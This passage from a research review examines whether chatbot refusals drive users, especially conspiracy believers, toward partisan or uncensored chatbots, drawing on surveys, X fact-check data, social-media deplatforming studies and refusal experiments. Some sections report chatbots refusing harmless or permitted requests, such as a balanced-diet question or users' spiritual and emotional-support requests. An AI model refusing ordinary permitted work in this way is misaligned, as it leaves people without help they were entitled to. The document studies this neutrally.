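Surveys show that ChatGPT is much more widely used than any other chatbot and that Grok has a modest following. Usage records from X show that Republicans there ask Grok for fact-checks more often than Democrats do. But the surveys barely measure use of the smaller partisan and uncensored products, and neither the surveys nor the usage records cover what happened to users before they chose a chatbot.

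### What the national surveys measured

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots, 44% use ChatGPT and 8% use Grok. Pew asked whether people "ever use" each chatbot, so someone who tried Grok twice counts the same as someone who talks to it every evening.

Pew found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. It did not publish a party breakdown for individual chatbots, so its figures can't show whether Republicans favour Grok.

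Pew asked about seven chatbot brands and gave no "other" option. Grok was the only one that could arguably be called partisan. Arya, Enoch, Truth Search AI and Uncensored AI were not on the list, and their use would be hard to measure with a survey of this size anyway. A chatbot with a million American users would reach just under 0.4% of adults. Pew put most of its brand questions to half the sample, about 2,560 people, so around ten of them would use that chatbot. Ten users are too few to draw conclusions about their politics or why they chose it.

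YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) used a narrower question, asking people who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider, and then which of those they liked or preferred using most.

| Chatbot | Adults who ever use it, from Gottfried and colleagues | Recent AI users who prefer it, from YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 33.7% |
| Gemini | 24% | 18.2% |
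| Copilot | 17% | 8.2% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 6.1% or less |
| Grok | 8% | 6.1% or less |
| Claude | 6% | 6.1% |

YouGov did not publish a party split for these rankings either. It published 23 questions from a separate survey of 1,082 adult citizens, *AI Usage* (2026), none of them about which chatbot people use, and left another 58 unreported. The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions did report results for each brand by party, but it measured familiarity, not use. It found that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT.

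The published Pew and YouGov questions also don't cover conspiracy theories. Party affiliation is a poor substitute for data on conspiracy belief, because most people in either party don't believe any given theory. Even a clear partisan preference for Grok would not show whether conspiracy believers share it.

Web traffic and app-store figures could help estimate how many people use Gab AI, Truth Search AI, Uncensored AI and Venice, another chatbot sold as uncensored. The figures would have to be numbers of users, since a growth rate like the one Uncensored AI claims means little without a starting number. They would also count conspiracy believers together with everyone else, much as model downloads do. Even a record of someone going straight from ChatGPT's website to Uncensored AI's would not show what ChatGPT had just told them.

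### Fact-checks on X

The best evidence on partisans' choices comes from X, where a user can tag a chatbot in a reply and get an answer beneath the post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, some version of "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it arrived on X.

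People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In posts announcing the paper, Rand put the gaps at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. Even so, if X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Democrats would make up nearly two in five of the partisans asking Grok. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a revised version of the paper from September 2026 has a slightly lower count of 1,555,275 requests and the same partisan pattern.

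Grok and Perplexity both rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, so Republicans who turn to Grok won't necessarily find support for their views. When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time. Those opposite ratings wouldn't always favour someone who chose Grok over Perplexity hoping for a friendlier one.

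Wack and Warren collected Grok's answers to real users' questions, which audits can only imitate. They took a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to fact-check, which gave them 47,899 queries. After dropping queries about deleted posts and about replies, they had Grok's answers about 24,439 posts. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and two people checked a sample of 100.

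| Grok's verdict | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined | 2.1% |

The 2.1% includes evasive replies and replies that Grok couldn't verify the claim, so outright refusals were rarer. It slightly understates how often individual users got no verdict, because Wack and Warren counted a post as declined only if nobody who asked about it got a true-or-false answer. The posts covered many topics, from war to sport, and the rate for conspiracy theories may have been different. Still, the refusal rate was low for questions people actually asked, which agrees with the recent audits.

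A user on X is more likely to get no reply at all. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it. Like a refusal, silence might send someone to another chatbot, but it gives them less reason to think that anyone is hiding something.

The requests also don't reliably show what people want from a chatbot. About 24% of the queries Wack and Warren studied were rhetorical or contained no question, as when users tag Grok to mock a post's author. Other users may want a public verdict to win an argument. A believer who wants to discuss the moon landing in private might choose a different chatbot.

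### Convenience or ideology

The popularity of Grok on X may have more to do with convenience than politics. Grok is X's own assistant, and its median response time in Wack and Warren's sample was 59 seconds. Someone who doubts a post can tag Grok without leaving the page, opening an account elsewhere or deciding which chatbot to trust, and may never have been refused by ChatGPT or even used it.

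There is some evidence that people on X switch tools because a new one is handy. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, X's system for letting users write and rate corrections to posts. Zhou and Hou projected what participation would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's introduction, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. This suggests that some users replaced Community Notes with Grok as a source of fact-checks, even though Community Notes had not refused them anything. Other changes on X at the time could also have contributed to the decline.

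Where a chatbot appears seems to affect its use outside X too. YouGov found that 10.3% of frontline and operational workers preferred Apple's Siri, compared with 4.8% of knowledge workers, and suggested that this was because Siri is built into a device they already carry. Pew's 8% for Grok presumably includes people who came across it on X. In a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked Grok users whether they had tagged it in a thread, used the chat window in X or seen its summaries there, but did not report their answers because fewer than 100 respondents used Grok.

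But convenience can't easily explain the whole partisan gap. Users can tag Perplexity on X just as they tag Grok, yet Perplexity's users lean Democratic while Grok's lean Republican. Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, who didn't have to seek out a chatbot. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but they did not split this way over Perplexity, so Grok's name itself carries a political meaning.

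The two explanations can be combined. If Grok is the default on X, the people making an active choice are those who tag Perplexity instead, and they are disproportionately Democrats. Part of the gap could therefore come from Democrats avoiding Musk's chatbot rather than Republicans seeking it out. That would be movement away from the more partisan product, the opposite of what we would expect from the displacement claim.

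Demographics complicate the comparison further. According to Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026), 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok. American men are more Republican than American women, so Grok's users would probably lean Republican even if politics played no part in their choice. Age has the opposite effect. Older Americans tend to be more Republican, but according to Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), only 3% of people aged 65 and over use Grok.

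### Why people distrust or leave mainstream assistants

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. The share who called each one a major reason was:

- 60% for not being interested
- 54% for concern about how their personal information would be used
- 45% for not trusting chatbots to give accurate information
- 29% for not knowing how to use them
- 3% for thinking others would judge them

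The list of possible answers included neither refusals nor political bias. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is politically slanted might have chosen the answer about accuracy, but so might someone who has seen it invent a court case. The question also combined people who had never tried a chatbot with any who had tried one and given up, though only the second group could tell us about leaving.

Prominent conservatives mostly complain about chatbots' answers rather than their refusals. In November 2025, an X user asked Grok and ChatGPT for "a hard yes or no" on whether Trump is a fascist. Both answered no, but ChatGPT added that many political scientists see fascistic tendencies in some of his rhetoric and actions. Vice President JD Vance responded to the comparison by calling some of the political bias in AI models "absurd", according to Mint's *Grok vs GPT on ‘Is Trump fascist?’*.

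*Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article in the conservative Western Journal about the Post's test, also objects to left-leaning answers. It quotes Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood, who says that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral.

In 2026, the group Just Facts argued that chatbots are misinformed as well as biased. It asked the paid versions of four chatbots 100 questions each, worded to elicit agreement with falsehoods associated with the left or the right. Poland's Rzeczpospolita reports the results in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu*, citing Fox News.

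| Chatbot | Correct on right-wing falsehoods | Correct on left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Just Facts chose the questions and decided which answers were correct, and people dispute the facts on some of the subjects, such as abortion and gun control. If the figures are roughly right, a conservative who left ChatGPT because of its bias and moved to Grok would hear fewer left-wing falsehoods and more right-wing ones. Grok failed 27% of the questions about right-wing falsehoods, compared with 6% for ChatGPT. Switching could therefore strengthen some false beliefs even if neither chatbot ever refused a request. This user would not return if ChatGPT corrected more and refused less, because he left over its answers.

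Complaints from politicians and commentators don't show that ordinary conservatives are leaving mainstream chatbots. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, while the gap for Anthropic was 1 point (Axios, 2026). Pew found a similar change in attitudes to the industry as a whole. 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, whereas the parties had not differed meaningfully two years earlier.

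People on the left have their own reasons to leave. In the QuitGPT campaign of 2026, people gave up ChatGPT over OpenAI's politics rather than its refusals. Someone who objects to those politics has little reason to pick a chatbot built for conservatives and might well choose Claude, another mainstream assistant. QuitGPT shows that some users will leave a chatbot on principle, but it is an example of the exit Hirschman described, not of displacement.

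It is hard to tell how much any of these motives matters. YouGov found that the share of recent AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points between February and July 2026, but did not record why. Gemini gained the most, 6.8 points, despite its record of avoiding political questions. Google was promoting Gemini heavily at the time, as YouGov points out, and most people choose an assistant for reasons unrelated to politics, so its growth doesn't show that conspiracy believers tolerate Gemini's caution.

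The public also supports some refusals. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 85% of respondents said AI tools should not be allowed to generate hate speech against protected groups, and 73% said they should not be allowed to recommend how people vote. YouGov did not ask about discussing conspiracy theories. Most users do not object to refusals in themselves, though they may feel differently when an assistant refuses their own question.

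### Why these data can't show that a refusal caused a move

Pew asked its respondents about chatbots once. A person who used Grok in February 2026 may have left ChatGPT the month before, or may never have used another chatbot. Surveys a year apart would show whether Grok's share had grown, but they would show who had switched only if the same people answered both times. Changes in share also would not reveal the circulation Hirschman described, in which each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them.

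The records from X are dated, so researchers could in principle follow one account's requests over time, but only on X. If Gemini refused to discuss the moon landing with a man on Monday and he asked Grok about it on X on Tuesday, the data would contain only his question to Grok.

Many people use more than one chatbot. The shares for Pew's seven brands add up to 116% of adults, but only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has about 2.4 of them. Since 44% of adults use ChatGPT, only about 5% use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Grok's share is 8%, so at least three in eight of its users must also use ChatGPT, and the true figure is probably much higher. A survey of brands doesn't show which questions these people take to which chatbot.

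A better survey would ask people whether a chatbot had ever declined to discuss something with them, what the subject was, and what they did next. It would also ask people whose chatbot had disagreed with them what they did next, so that researchers could compare how often each group left. A believer might well remember a correction as censorship, however. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking volunteers to share their chat histories from every service they use, although people who distrust institutions would be the least likely to volunteer.

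## What users did when social media platforms banned them

Nobody has tracked where chatbot users go after a refusal, but researchers have followed people from one social media site to another after a ban. Some moved to more permissive sites, and members of a conspiracy forum moved far more often than members of a forum that mocked fat people. The communities they rebuilt were usually smaller, and some became more hostile. A refusal is much milder than a ban, so it probably drives fewer people away for good, but it may send more people elsewhere for a single question.

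### How researchers follow people between sites

Most of the studies match usernames to track people across sites. If the same name appears on Reddit before a ban and on a rival site afterwards, researchers assume it belongs to one person. This method misses everyone who picks a new name, and it can mistake two people who use the same name for one.

Researchers also have to estimate what users would have done without the ban, because some people leave every site over time. In an interrupted time series, they fit a trend to the period before the ban, extend it, and treat a sudden break from it as the ban's effect, though other news at the same time can also cause a break. In a difference-in-differences design, they compare the change among affected users with the change among similar, unaffected users. This usually gives a better estimate, provided the two groups would have changed in the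 same way without the ban.

### Closed forums on Reddit

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, and the company can close one without expelling its members. In 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, where people ridiculed photos of overweight strangers, and the racist r/CoonTown. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, matched each of 22,211 r/fatpeoplehate users with a user of similar account age, popularity and activity from related forums that stayed open. After the ban, 21.2% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of their matches, so the ban probably caused about half of the departures.

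For the 3,347 users of r/CoonTown, the difference was only 3.6 points, though they also deleted their accounts more often than the users they were paired with (21.3% against 13.4%). These figures measure departures from Reddit and don't show whether the users moved to another site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a Reddit clone with almost no moderation, but some of those people may have kept using Reddit.

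*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) is the study most relevant to the displacement claim. It compares r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, estimating what each forum's members did in the six months after Reddit closed it. r/GreatAwakening, closed in September 2018, was the largest Reddit forum for QAnon, a theory that a cabal of cannibals and paedophiles conspired against Donald Trump. The table gives the estimates, with the second and fourth rows calculated by subtraction.

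| What members did | r/GreatAwakening | r/fatpeoplehate |
|---|---|---|
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 32% | 4% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | About 41% | About 15% |
| Stayed on Reddit only | 17% | 65% |
| Left Reddit without joining Voat | About 10% | About 16% |

If these figures are right, almost three-quarters of the QAnon forum's members went to a more permissive site after Reddit banned the forum. Reddit had not banned the members themselves, so they could have stayed and discussed other subjects. This is the best evidence from social media that conspiracy believers are unusually willing to switch platforms.

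These estimates are probably too high. Monti and colleagues counted nearly all new users of Voat's two QAnon forums in those six months as having come from r/GreatAwakening, but some could have come from other sites, or from the thousands of subscribers who read r/GreatAwakening without posting. They directly matched the usernames of only 1,341 of the 24,569 members. They also had no comparison group to account for ordinary turnover. They found that about 20% of r/fatpeoplehate members left Reddit, almost the same as the 21% in the earlier study, where half the departures were ordinary turnover.

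The contrast between the two forums may also have less to do with conspiracy theories than with whether members had somewhere else to go. Voat was tiny in 2015, when Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate. By 2018 it had grown considerably and already had QAnon forums that r/GreatAwakening's members could join. Believers who want an affirming chatbot today have several to choose from, so their position is more like that of the QAnon group.

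Many members used both sites, as people can with chatbots. Others found what they wanted without leaving Reddit. The researchers matched some members by name, and of those who stayed, 70% posted in r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and 38% in r/conspiracy.

A much larger wave of forum closures caused no visible exodus from Reddit. In June 2020 the site closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content but let their members keep their accounts. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the 112 largest of these forums early that year. They stopped using Reddit at about the same rate as everyone else. The most active members commented roughly 5% more on the rest of the site, with the increase coming from members of left-wing forums.

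Both results can be true if most members of closed forums can find something else to read on Reddit but members of a forum built around one theory can't. Many members of one forum could also have left without much effect on the average over 112 forums. A refusal about the moon landing is more like these closures than like an expulsion, because the user loses only one subject.

The studies also differ on how much hate speech fell among the people who stayed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that their use of hate words fell by at least 80%, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko found about 20% fewer slurs. Part of the larger drop came from closing the forums where people had been posting hate speech, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues included comments in those forums and Di Lizia and Shevchenko did not.

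### Smaller communities and harsher language

Some forums moved as a group. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020, and they largely went to thedonald.win, a site their moderators had set up months earlier. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, had moved to their own site in 2017. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before and after each move. The number of people posting fell from 80,002 to 38,510 in the Trump community and from 18,088 to 2,270 in the incel community. Both new sites also attracted fewer newcomers.

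The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit. Members of thedonald.win whose usernames matched Reddit accounts had averaged 127 posts on Reddit in the earlier period, compared with 37 for the whole Reddit forum, so the ban mostly filtered out casual members. After moving, a typical matched member posted a little over half as often as before.

The researchers measured hostility with software that scores how rude or disrespectful a post is. On thedonald.win, the share of highly toxic posts among those mentioning the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, rose by 42% from its earlier average. Individual users also became about 32% more toxic after they moved, so the loss of milder members can't explain the whole rise. Among the incels, toxicity did not change significantly.

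The Trump community therefore became smaller but more hostile. Its daily posts fell by 55% right after the move. If the share of posts that were toxic rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues don't think this calculation settles whether the ban helped, since nobody knows how toxic posts translate into harm offline.

The other studies support the claim that bans shrink an audience more consistently than the claim that they make the remaining users more extreme. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, by Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021), examined Gab users whose accounts Twitter or Reddit had suspended. The Twitter users had averaged 7,764 followers there and averaged 167 on Gab. They posted more often on Gab, but only about 20% became much more toxic, and about 60% became slightly less so. The Reddit users became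 more toxic overall. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 well-known people and found that attention to them fell across the internet.

Ali and colleagues can't tell us what share of suspended users moved to Gab, because they started with people on Gab and searched backwards for suspended accounts. Their sample leaves out people who gave up social media after a suspension or opened a new Twitter account instead. Some of the people they found had joined Gab before their suspension. Only 59% of the Twitter users and 76% of the Reddit users opened their Gab accounts after they stopped posting on the old site.

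Toxicity is also a poor measure of belief. People can write more harshly on a new site because nobody there deletes their posts, even if their beliefs haven't changed. In Monti and colleagues' study, the share of toxic messages rose by 9 percentage points among QAnon followers on Voat and by 7 in the fat-shaming group. This suggests lack of moderation mattered more than conspiracy belief. None of these studies measured whether moving made people more certain of a theory.

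### Twitter and Parler after 6 January 2021

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 users and found that less misinformation circulated after the removals. The 1,361 people in the panel who lost their accounts had shared nearly 25% of its misinformation, according to Research Career's *De-platform effect checked*. Their followers also retweeted less misinformation.

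Many people who had shared misinformation left Twitter after the January 2021 bans, even though they had not been banned themselves. They are a closer comparison to chatbot users who are refused an answer than the banned accounts are, because they could have stayed. McCabe and colleagues could not determine how much of the change on Twitter the bans caused, because the bans coincided with the January 6 attack and its aftermath. Twitter's records alone also can't show where the people who left went.

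A survey that began before the attack gives a better idea of who left. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had stated their politics in autumn 2020. By April 2022, 443 were gone or inactive, and conservatives were more likely to be among them, but there was no mass departure from Twitter. The news that people shared became more extreme right after the bans, then drifted back towards the centre. People may have calmed down, or some of the angriest may have left, but a gap of more than a year in the data makes it hard to tell.

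Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, found that many users also told their followers they intended to join alternative sites. Announcing a move takes little effort, and some of these users may have kept tweeting.

Removing accounts did not always reduce the spread of similar material on Twitter itself. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that after one round of removals, tweets from related right-wing commentators became 88% more viral. Attention may have shifted to the accounts that remained. The two studies of Twitter covered different accounts and material, so both could be right.

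Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, went offline on 11 January 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it, and came back on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. The data came from paid volunteers who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. While Parler was offline, its users' chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 percentage points on phones. Their total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly.

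This is the most complete measurement of movement in these studies, because it covers many destinations and counts people who only read. But the people it follows had already chosen a fringe site. It suggests that someone who loses access to Arya or Uncensored AI would soon find a replacement, which is different from leaving ChatGPT or Gemini after a refusal. Similarly, after Voat closed in December 2020, about half of its QAnon users moved to another site, Poal, according to a study summarised in *No Easy Way Out* (2023).

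### Why a refusal is not a ban

A banned user has to go elsewhere or open a new account, but someone whose request is refused can keep using the chatbot for everything else. The best evidence of how much this difference matters comes from Gettr, a Twitter clone popular with the far right. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users posted on Gettr, while 10% of the others posted there and 69% were active on Twitter.

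Both groups posted similar material to the same audience, so political differences probably don't explain the gap, although the banned users may have been more committed. Events in January 2022 support this. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, brought many followers with him and quit after ten days. Many users then left, but banned users who had been there since July 2021 left no faster than before. People who could return to Twitter did so. Users can always return to a chatbot that has refused a request, so they should be much less likely than banned users to leave for good.

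Chatbot users have no community on the platform, which can make them either less or more likely to leave. The moderators of r/The_Donald pinned posts advertising their new site and let members reserve their old usernames there. QAnon followers rebuilt about 17% of their old connections on Voat, more than chance would explain. Users whom Gemini refuses get no such invitation and may not know that Arya exists, which makes them less likely to move. But they also have no friends or followers to leave behind, and those ties are a large part of what keeps people on a social network. The lack of an invitation probably matters more for curious users, who don't want to search for an alternative, than for believers who already spend time in forums where others recommend one.

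Changing chatbots is also easier than changing social networks, because a new chatbot works immediately, while a new social network is of little use until other people join it. Users are therefore probably more likely to leave a chatbot, especially for a single question. Going back is easier too, so many may leave for only a few minutes.

The wish to be heard draws people back to mainstream social media. Mekacher and colleagues found that people with access to both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter, and suggest that arguing with opponents was part of its appeal. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no audience, so someone discussing the moon landing has no such reason to return to Gemini. This raises the exit rate a little.

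The clearest benefit of a ban is that fewer people see the banned material. A chat with an AI assistant has no audience to reduce, so a refusal has to be justified by its effect on the user. Shrinking a community may make a ban worthwhile even if the community becomes more hostile, but this argument can't be used to defend refusals.

These studies compare a ban with no ban, so even a perfect estimate from them would not show what share of users leave when they are corrected rather than banned.

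### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

One case involves a chatbot instead of a social network. Users of the app Replika talk to an artificial companion, and many had romantic or sexual relationships with theirs. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Users could still talk to their companions about other things, but the companions now turned down requests they used to accept, which is much closer to an AI assistant's refusal than any social media ban is.

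Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the reaction through users' Reddit posts and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. People who post about an app on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, so the posts can't show how common these feelings were.

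The researchers measured grief and dissatisfaction, not whether users moved to other apps. Some users recommended rival apps to one another, but no known study counted how many switched, kept both apps or stopped. In March 2023 Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February, apparently because of their complaints. This gave some of them a reason to stay or come back.

Replika's users had lost part of a relationship, and often a feature they had paid for. A person who asks Gemini one question about the moon and is refused has much less reason to be upset, so even a full count of the users who left Replika would probably overstate how many people leave after an ordinary refusal.

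## Experiments on reactions to refusal and on choosing a chatbot

Experiments come closer than surveys or platform bans to showing how a person would have reacted to a different reply, because researchers can randomly assign different replies to similar people and compare the results. In some experiments, researchers have measured how much people dislike refusals, and in others, which chatbot people choose when the options differ in politics. No known experiment has measured both in conspiracy believers, so any link between the two is an inference.

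### How much people dislike a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot replies each. The replies were to innocent-looking questions, such as how vaccines work or what theories exist about alien life. Participants first read a good or bad reason for asking. For the vaccine question, the good reason was research for a medical student's assignment, and the bad one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

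GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a full answer, a deliberately vague answer, and three kinds of refusal. The vague answer, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, gives general information without mentioning that anything has been held back. Participants saw every kind of reply, and the researchers varied which subject went with which kind, so a dislike of certain subjects can't explain the results. The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

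| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Vague answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The last column is the closest these experiments come to measuring how many users would leave. A flat refusal lowered people's stated willingness to keep using the chatbot by 3 points, and giving a reason or offering related help recovered only about a quarter of that. Gemini's stock reply in 2024, which suggested a Google search, most resembles a refusal with an offer of help. If these ratings applied to the man asking about the moon landing, the suggestion would have done little to keep him using Gemini.

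The design probably exaggerates the drop, though. One of the questions was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and refusing such a harmless question makes a chatbot look broken. Participants also tested unnamed chatbots for a few minutes, so they lacked the reasons to stay that someone who has used Gemini for a year has. And finding another chatbot takes at least a little effort, while saying that you are unlikely to keep using one takes none.

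The reason for asking made almost no difference by itself. Participants disliked refusals even when playing someone with a harmful purpose, and in some comparisons they disliked them more in that role. Their reactions depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations of how much the chatbot should share. This fits the idea in reactance theory that a refusal takes little away from someone who never expected an answer. A believer who already assumes that Google will refuse to answer him may be less annoyed than a curious user who doesn't.

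None of the five replies in this study was a correction, which is the study's main gap as evidence on the displacement claim. A full answer gave participants what they had asked for without telling them that they were wrong. The study therefore shows that refusing loses much more goodwill than complying, but not whether refusing loses more than disagreeing.

The result for vague answers is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to correct conspiracy theories, because a vague answer about Apollo 11 might keep a user in the conversation without telling him that the landing happened. Developers don't seem to be deliberately moving towards such answers. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models rarely gave vague answers, and that the programs developers use to score replies during training often ranked them last.

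### False answers please people more than refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals mixed in with ordinary answers, which is closer to how people encounter them. Each of their 599 American participants read 18 questions and replies. The chatbot refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of its other replies were true and half were false, and participants had to judge which were true. In some groups, the chatbot explained its refusals by saying either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

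People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. The reported differences imply average scores of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a 5-point scale. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they were not simply fooled into preferring false answers to refusals.

This helps explain how a chatbot that affirms conspiracy theories could satisfy someone who doesn't entirely trust it. It also gives some support to correcting false beliefs. Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, so some of the true answers presumably contradicted what participants thought, yet true answers were still the most popular. But the researchers left out politics, religion, superstition and other polarizing subjects, and few people are as attached to a mistaken idea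 about biology as conspiracy believers are to their theories.

Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. When the chatbot refused twice in 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Current assistants refuse factual questions far less often than the chatbot did in either group, so a reason might help a typical user. It might not help a believer who uses an assistant only to discuss his theory, because an assistant that consistently refuses that subject would refuse nearly everything he asks.

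The reasons given for refusing would also sound different if the subject were a conspiracy theory. All the refusals in the experiment were for lack of knowledge. A chatbot that declined to discuss the moon landing because it had "found conflicting information" would seem to concede that the landing is in doubt. A refusal that cited company policy could look like the institutional rejection that the believers Barkun describes take as confirmation. None of the experiments here compared how believers react to these explanations.

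Nahar and colleagues' other main result is evidence against displacement. At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. Although people disliked the individual refusals, the five groups' average ratings of the system did not differ significantly.

Timing may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large drop in willingness that Zheng and colleagues found. They asked straight after each reply, while Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 replies, at least 14 of which were answers. A refused user may well briefly want to leave and then carry on, though they could still take that one question to another chatbot.

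Participants with a high need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike uncertainty, were less forgiving. They rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher on a 5-point scale than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Such users might be more likely to leave after a refusal and easier to mislead wherever they go next. However, they were no more dissatisfied with the refusals than other people were, and the study did not measure conspiracy belief, so it doesn't show whether believers resemble them.

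Participants rated the answers of chatbots that refused some questions as neither more nor less accurate than those of the chatbot that always answered. Refusing therefore didn't make the chatbots' other answers more credible, the way an expert might gain credibility by admitting the limits of what she knows. The result also counts against the idea that one refusal makes people distrust everything the assistant says later, at least on nonpolitical subjects.

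### Users who described being refused

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people about refusals they had experienced in real life. They surveyed 32 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support.

One of the six interviewed users did switch. This person had used ChatGPT for support and as a spiritual guide, and found its refusals to discuss ritual and prayer insulting. They "opted for Gemini", which couldn't go as deep as they wanted but gave them some guidance. Gemini is also a mainstream assistant, and it had avoided the most questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' audit. The switch resembles Hirschman's description of customers circulating among unsatisfactory suppliers more than it resembles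 displacement.

Others stayed or gave up. A man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was furious when it wouldn't talk to him, but later decided that it had been right to send him to get help. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. Tang and colleagues wanted to describe how a refusal unfolds, not count outcomes, and one case of switching among six volunteers can't show how common switching is.

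The interviews do show how a refusal can damage trust. One man was chatting about how alcohol affected him as he aged when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. Afterwards he wondered what would happen to the information he had shared, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. Another user took the stock wording as a "corporate message". These people were not conspiracy believers, and they had come for comfort rather than facts. If they could read surveillance and corporate motives into a refusal, someone who already suspects powerful institutions could do so more easily.

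Their preferences about wording also conflict with what one would guess from the ratings. One woman came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she said were camouflaged, because a blunt reply at least let her tell when she had triggered a refusal. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw each reply once, and a vague answer that pleases people the first time may irritate them once they learn to recognise it.

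### Choosing between a left and a right chatbot

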